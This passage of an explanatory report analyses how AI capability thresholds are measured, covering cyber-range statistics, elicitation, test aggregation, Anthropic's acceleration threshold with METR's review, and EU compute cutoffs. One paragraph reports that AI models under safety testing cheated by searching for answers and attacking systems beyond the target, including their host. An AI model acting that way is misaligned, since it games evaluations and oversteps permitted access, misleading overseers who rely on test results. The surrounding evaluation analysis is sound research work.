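| 3 | GPT-5.5, as reported by AISI | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 31% to 83% |

An earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts. The rise to six could be due to chance, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45 percent would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had better evidence of progress from its other range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before.

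Anterola and colleagues propose using The Last Ones to set a minimum cyber threshold for all companies. A model would cross it when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that a single noisy attempt would not decide the verdict, and they specify the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that gives wider ranges than Wilson's. But the lower end of that interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. With one completion in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 percent, so a single lucky attempt is enough to cross the threshold.

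An unlucky series of attempts can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that truly completes a task 10 percent of the time fails all ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

| True completion rate | Chance of no completion in 10 attempts | In 30 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
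| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The floor also becomes easier to cross as the number of attempts grows. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would usually stay below it in ten attempts and usually cross it in a hundred, so Anterola and colleagues sensibly want evaluators to fix the number in advance. Chance would still matter with a higher bar. If the lower end of the interval had to be above 5 percent, a model would need three completions in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 would cross the line with only one of its two reported results. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any higher rate would need its own justification, and because no model had completed the range before 2026.

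Their table lists the true completion rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, as below 5 percent. Ten failures are too few to establish that. A model with true success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An evaluator who sees no successes in n attempts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. After a hundred attempts with no successes, the limit is about 3 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. For ten attempts, the rule gives a limit of 30 percent, while the exact limit is 26 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, an evaluator would need 59 failures in a row.

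*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes the point with a proof that, for any fixed limit on the number of independent trials, a clean result isn't informative evidence of safety if the harm is rare enough. The medical guide also includes the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A similar question applies to AI safety tests, since a model may fail every attempt only because testers gave it too little time or poor tools.

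### Time, tools and retries

Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early case. In the first results from a security test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the model better *scaffolding*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. The model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. With a cutoff between 5 and 71 percent, the verdict would have depended on the scaffolding.

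McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects separately in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They raised the limit on *tokens*, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, above the usual level. They also let the models submit new answers after the first one. In another test, they compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

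| Benchmark | More tokens than usual | Repeated submissions | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

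The figures are average gains in percentage points (for HealthBench, the first is in the benchmark's own points). They overlap, so they cannot be added together. McFadyen and colleagues also raised the token limit by different amounts. They almost doubled it on SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, and raised it from 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath results are the least certain because they come from only 12 problems. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam was 42 percent with one long run and 61 percent with ten short ones, so a cutoff of 50 percent would have produced opposite verdicts.

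More tokens raised cyberattack scores considerably but barely changed software engineering scores. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security laboratory Irregular found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the token budget that evaluators typically allow. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the models' success rates on AISI's tasks. The models solved about 8 percent of these tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

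A fixed token budget lowers models' scores most on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that an AI system uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long ones. A fixed budget can also hide progress between model generations. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

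The proposed minimum threshold for cyber allows 100 million tokens per attempt. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no completions at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. The token limit is therefore another cutoff, and it can be far below what an attacker could afford. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

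Evaluators often report results from repeated attempts as *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its expected pass@1 is 10 percent and its pass@10 is about 65 percent. The "any completion in ten" rule is in effect a pass@10 test on a single task. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly and knows when an attempt has worked. It overstates the danger when each failure seriously sets the attacker back or when the attacker cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

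A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points if they told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points if they didn't. Someone testing an exploit gets this kind of feedback from the target computer, but a novice who asks for advice on a laboratory procedure usually doesn't.

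Test conditions can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models searched the internet for solutions to AISI's cyber tests or attacked systems other than the test's target, including the one hosting the model. Evaluators who don't notice the cheating will count a test passed this way as evidence of hacking skill.

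Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. This standard is too strict for misuse by people, as they partly concede. If an evaluator can get more out of a model than any likely attacker could, the test results are useful evidence that the model would not help that attacker. This evidence applies only to attackers with comparable skills and resources, so a rule-out (a finding that a model is clearly below a capability threshold) should state the budget, tools and number of attempts used in testing. Such limits are harder to justify for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that nobody managed to elicit.

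### One verdict from several tests

Most assessments use several tests, so the verdict also depends on how the developer combines them. A developer could judge a model dangerous if any score is over its cutoff, or only if all of them are. Suppose there are five tests, and a harmless model has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff on each, while a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance. If the tests err independently, a developer who counts any score over its cutoff would judge a harmless model dangerous about 41 percent of the time and would almost never miss a dangerous one. Requiring all five scores to be over would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the developer would miss a dangerous model about 67 percent of the time.

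| The developer judges a model dangerous if | Harmless model judged dangerous | Dangerous model judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| any test is over the line | 41% | 99.97% |
| at least three tests are over the line | 0.9% | 94% |
| all five tests are over the line | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five is an excellent compromise if the tests err independently, but tests of similar skills tend to err together. If all five always gave the same result, every rule would have the same error rates as a single test, 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives. Real sets of tests fall between these two extremes. Three of OpenAI's four laboratory tests gave adjusted scores over the line, so Astra would have counted as dangerous under an "any" rule or a majority rule but not under an "all" rule.

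Developers can also influence the verdict under either rule. Under an "any" rule, each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm, so a company can avoid an unwelcome verdict by running fewer tests. Under an "all" rule, it can avoid one by adding a test that is too hard for any current model.

The structure of the threat is a better basis for choosing. If an attack requires several steps in sequence, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probability of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Five steps with an 80 percent chance each give a 33 percent chance overall. If an attacker can use either of two independent routes, with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if a deceptive email has a 30 percent chance of working and a software flaw has a 40 percent chance, the attacker has a 58 percent chance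 overall. An "all" rule therefore suits tests of steps an attacker must complete, while an "any" rule suits tests of alternative routes to the same harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) applies similar reasoning to *bottlenecks*, the missing skills that currently prevent people from causing severe harm. If a model doesn't help people overcome an essential bottleneck, a developer can argue that the risk is low even if the model does well on everything else. This argument depends on experts having identified the bottlenecks correctly, and an attacker may be able to get the missing skill from a colleague or another tool.

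The Forum also describes a sequence of tests that avoids basing the verdict on a simple count. A developer first compares a new model with older ones it has already judged safe. If the new model is more capable, the developer tests the bottlenecks, and if none remains, it simulates a large part of the attack. A high score on an early test then leads to a better test instead of a final verdict. The Forum says that in practice developers often work in a less orderly way and run several kinds of test at once.

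### Gradual progress that looks sudden

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, counting only completed attacks can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. At 90 percent per step, it completes the whole attack 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the figure is 19 percent, and at 98 percent it is 52 percent.

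In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric had created many of the apparent jumps in ability that other researchers had reported as language models grew. In arithmetic, for example, small models scored near zero and large ones much higher, but an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, scores rose smoothly with model size.

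In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tasks, models performed no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, then improved. This pattern held even with continuous metrics rather than all-or-nothing ones. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains some jumps, but some abilities may still not develop gradually.

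On The Last Ones, the average number of steps that models completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run in that period reached step 22, but no model finished the attack. With 100 million tokens, Anterola and colleagues list averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, and 22 for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which sometimes did. They regard the first completions as a real change in what models can do, but the averages suggest that models had been approaching that point for some time.

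Step counts can also mislead, because the steps are not equally difficult. AISI estimated that the 22 steps in the best run would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack. The model finished 69 percent of the steps but only about 43 percent of the work, measured in expert time. Completed attacks may still be the better measure of harm when an attacker gains little from getting halfway, but evaluators also need partial results for early warning.

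### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when the best models score too high for it to tell them apart any longer. It can still show that a model has an ability, but not where that ability ends. If a model succeeds in all ten attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate on that task is above 74 percent, but learns nothing about harder tasks. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, from their possible indicators because the best models already score about 93 percent.

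One response is to restrict the model, as AISI does by allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task in the cyber exercises it uses to track progress over time. Without that limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate the trend. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit helps with comparing models, but a low score under it would be weak grounds for ruling out danger.

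Evaluators can also rely on other evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on its mistakes with subtle instructions and research priorities, the trend from earlier models, and a little information from Anthropic. The judgment was reasonable, and METR said that a more confident one would require more time, tests and information. But the trend is weak evidence against a sudden leap, which is when an upper limit would matter most.

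The most direct solution is a harder test, though it may not stay useful for long. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the institute's most difficult cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off for the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The range clearly separates Sol from the two newer models, but its completion rate cannot show which Astra model is more capable or how much harder a network either could break into.

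## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold

When tests no longer show the limits of a model's abilities, a developer can look at how much the model speeds up the developer's own work. Anthropic does this for AI research, and one way to cross its threshold is for automation to help double the company's pace of progress. The fear is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones, each round faster than the last, until new abilities arrive faster than people can test them. In 2026, several estimates of Anthropic's speedup were just below two, so small choices in the measurement could determine whether the threshold was crossed.

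### From task tests to a staff survey

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records most of the steps.

| Date | What the threshold covered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Models that can replicate and adapt on their own | Tests chosen in advance |
| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
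| March 2025 | *Lower:* fully automates entry-level AI research. *Upper:* dramatically speeds up the growth of AI systems' effective scale. | Task tests, then a staff survey |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace the research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | A capability index and other internal data |

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The original autonomy threshold became a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached it would get more testing but would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had decided that this ability did not require them.

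By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially chose an answer other than the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

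That was not quite true. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no because this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have reported 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped the objection from its updated review.

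The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest one covered everything from 0 to 50 percent, so the survey had its own cutoff, which was strangely high for ruling out a catastrophic risk. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, the result would have been a unanimous no. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

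The framing may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and it labeled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Even without any pressure, this corrects only mistakes that overstate the risk. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five participants hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR regarded the small sample as a minor weakness.

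METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affects their work, based on its earlier trials with software developers. In answers to a related question, reported in the system card for Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speedup from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent. These estimates can all be honest, because a person who codes twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

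METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. But it objected that Anthropic's question was too narrow. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even though no researcher was fully replaceable.

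### The conditions in version 3.4

The current policy covers that possibility. Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of these statements is true:

1. Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

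The second route has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training computation and algorithms three times as efficient, which together multiply the effective scale of training by 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), as two normal years would.

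The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If computation still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power stays on its old path, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much effective labor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, suggests about tenfold after allowing for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally reported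 a speedup of about 12, which is consistent with that estimate, although METR's doubts about such reports apply here too.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year in the fastest period before AI contributed much. Progress has since become harder, so the index would now rise by only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it rises by 12. That is double the expected rate without AI, but it does not meet the threshold under version 3.4 because it is only 1.2 times the earlier rate.

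Anthropic added this clarification on July 8, 2026, a week before it fixed the set of models for its next risk assessment. It reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well stay steady instead of accelerating. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is sound within limits, but the offset might not last. If the other causes of the slowdown stopped getting worse while AI kept improving, the pace would jump with little warning. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, might be sensible.

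### How to calculate the ratio

The calculation starts with a single number for each model's overall ability. The research organization Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available results, and C becomes the basis of the model's index score. Models can then share a scale even if they have not all taken the same tests, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale when easier ones saturate.

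Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that AECI gives more weight to coding and to tasks a model does on its own, while mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the high end. On AECI, Claude Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months, or three times the normal pace, but outside estimates put the same model on trend on Epoch's index. Todd prefers AECI for judging acceleration because coding ability matters more for starting a feedback loop, but outsiders cannot run Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

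An analyst next plots the index scores against time and chooses a break date, when the acceleration is thought to have begun. The analyst fits one straight line to the models before that date and another to those after it. The slope of each line is the points gained per year, and the speedup is the later slope divided by the earlier one. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

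The ratio does not depend on the units, since multiplying every score by ten would make both slopes ten times steeper. But the method assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one near the bottom. If each point gained by recent models represents less progress, the ratio will exaggerate the acceleration.

It is also sensitive to modest changes in either slope, as these invented figures show.

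| Analysis | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Slightly lower estimate of earlier progress | 9.5 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Fastest earlier period used as the baseline | 12 | 19 | 1.6 |
| A strong unreleased model added at the end | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |

Moving the break date changes the result too. Suppose the true pace doubled from 10 to 20 points a year exactly one year ago. An analyst who places the break six months too early will mix half a year of slow progress with a year of fast progress. The index rose by 25 points over those 18 months, or about 17 a year, so the measured ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.7.

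Fitting a straight line can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could suggest that Mythos was a one-time leap and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. The difference matters because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration that feeds on itself.

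### Estimates on both sides of two

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, which helps explain the public wording, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

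METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because although both descriptions are accurate, someone who reads "less than two" cannot tell whether the speedup is 1.97 or 1.2.

METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures, which appear below with two earlier ones that Mowshowitz took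 from Anthropic's system cards.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| A system card for Claude Haiku | about 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

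According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who sees only the public models would therefore find a smaller speedup than someone inside the company.

The confidence interval contains two, so the index cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The interval is 1.3 wide, while 1.97 is only 0.03 below two. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio exceeds two. Even that estimate is more precise than the index supports, because other reasonable analyses gave results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

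The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the threshold has clearly been crossed. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artifact, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR still judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

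That judgment rested on more than the index. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up its rivals. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it was free to discuss and which it was not. But outsiders must take the strongest part of the case on trust, and METR concedes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

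Under version 3.4 of the policy, it must also be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra pace in a speedup of 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, which is less than double but easily meets the requirement. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

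So the verdict depends mostly on how sure Anthropic has to be about the rate, and the policy doesn't specify a level of confidence. In August, Anthropic privately admitted that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two. That would have been enough to meet the threshold under the precautionary rule it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Instead, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold because its central estimate was just under two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold with the models it had on July 15.

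### A model below the line and a company above it

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Cotra noted that in early November Anthropic was telling investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

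Anthropic then concluded, in a system card published on November 9, that the model under assessment had not met the threshold. But in a stock-market filing on November 10, it stated that the company had met the threshold, judging by the progress it expected.

The statements are compatible because a system card covers a particular model, while the filing covers the whole company, including unreleased models and work in progress. Anthropic can reasonably find that the model could not replace its research staff and does not by itself show a doubled pace. The policy's second route to the threshold depends on the company's pace, which is not a property of any single model.

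The words "observe or expect" make a second difference. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before the acceleration and by 19 in the past year, and the company's forecasts for its next models imply 22 in the coming year. The observed ratio is 1.9, just short of a doubling, but the expected ratio is 2.2. Under version 3.4, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold as long as automation is a plausible cause.

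Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to disclose serious risks early, because investors can sue over a material omission. They face less of that pressure when they write a system card. This difference may have affected how Anthropic decided a close call in each document, though it doesn't make either statement wrong.

For the purposes of the policy, the filing is more informative than the system card. A reader of the system card alone could easily conclude that Anthropic was still below its threshold. The threshold's wording makes such confusion easy because it sets no time horizon for the expected progress and no minimum probability. A company that expects to double its pace next month and one that thinks doubling within two years is slightly more likely than not could both claim to have met the threshold, or both deny it.

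### What crossing the line changes

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models when it meets the threshold, whereas OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt to development. Anthropic once promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

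At this threshold, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to protect a model from well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, and controls that would stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model. It does not commit to meeting these standards on its own. Its plans include doing ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for threats, regularly checking its models' behavior, and publishing risk reports.

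Two commitments to delay development depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. If Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or will have one very soon, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Crossing the threshold may therefore not lead to any delay in a close race with secretive competitors.

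The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold concerns external review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's August verdict was "not yet", so no such review was compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one but had not, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the August *Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider study.

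The policy requires a review of reports on models that cross the threshold, but the November 10 filing was about the company. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic say that it has met the threshold as a company but that none of its models is highly capable, and so avoid a compulsory review. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, since a company's pace can only double through the models it uses.

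The August verdict had little visible effect on Anthropic's other decisions. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

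METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent if the threshold is, as METR called it, an "early warning threshold". A doubled pace of progress is weak evidence of how much harm today's models can do, but it leaves less time to prepare for the next ones. At twice the earlier rate, safeguards that Anthropic expected to need in two years would be needed in one.

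## Training-compute cutoffs in law

A law has to tell companies in advance whether it applies to them, so legislators can't easily rely on tests of a finished model. Several have instead used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the law firm Cravath, regulators treat this number as a rough measure of a model's sophistication, and expect sophisticated general models to bring risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

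### The European line at 10²⁵

The European Union's AI Act sets its cutoff at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force since July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model above that cutoff is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

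Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training-compute cutoff or learning that a model will cross it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission will judge these arguments. The provider has the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or forecasts of them. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception, and the obligations apply while the Commission decides.

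To rebut the presumption, a provider must usually show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission says this standard will rise as models improve. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations could therefore leave the category because other models have overtaken it, even though it is as capable as before. That makes sense if the aim is to concentrate on the most advanced models, but it means the classification depends partly on a model's rank as well as its danger.

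The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (the learned values in a model) and the size or quality of its training data. The cutoff therefore determines whether the provider must argue for an exception (above it) or the Commission must justify a designation (below it).

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission takes this to mean that the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

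The original provider must count its own later training toward the model's total compute. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If its provider uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. If another company does the same work instead, it has used only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

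### How to estimate the number

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model uses every parameter in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula is for *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. These two invented models are on either side of the European line:

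| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | no |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | yes |

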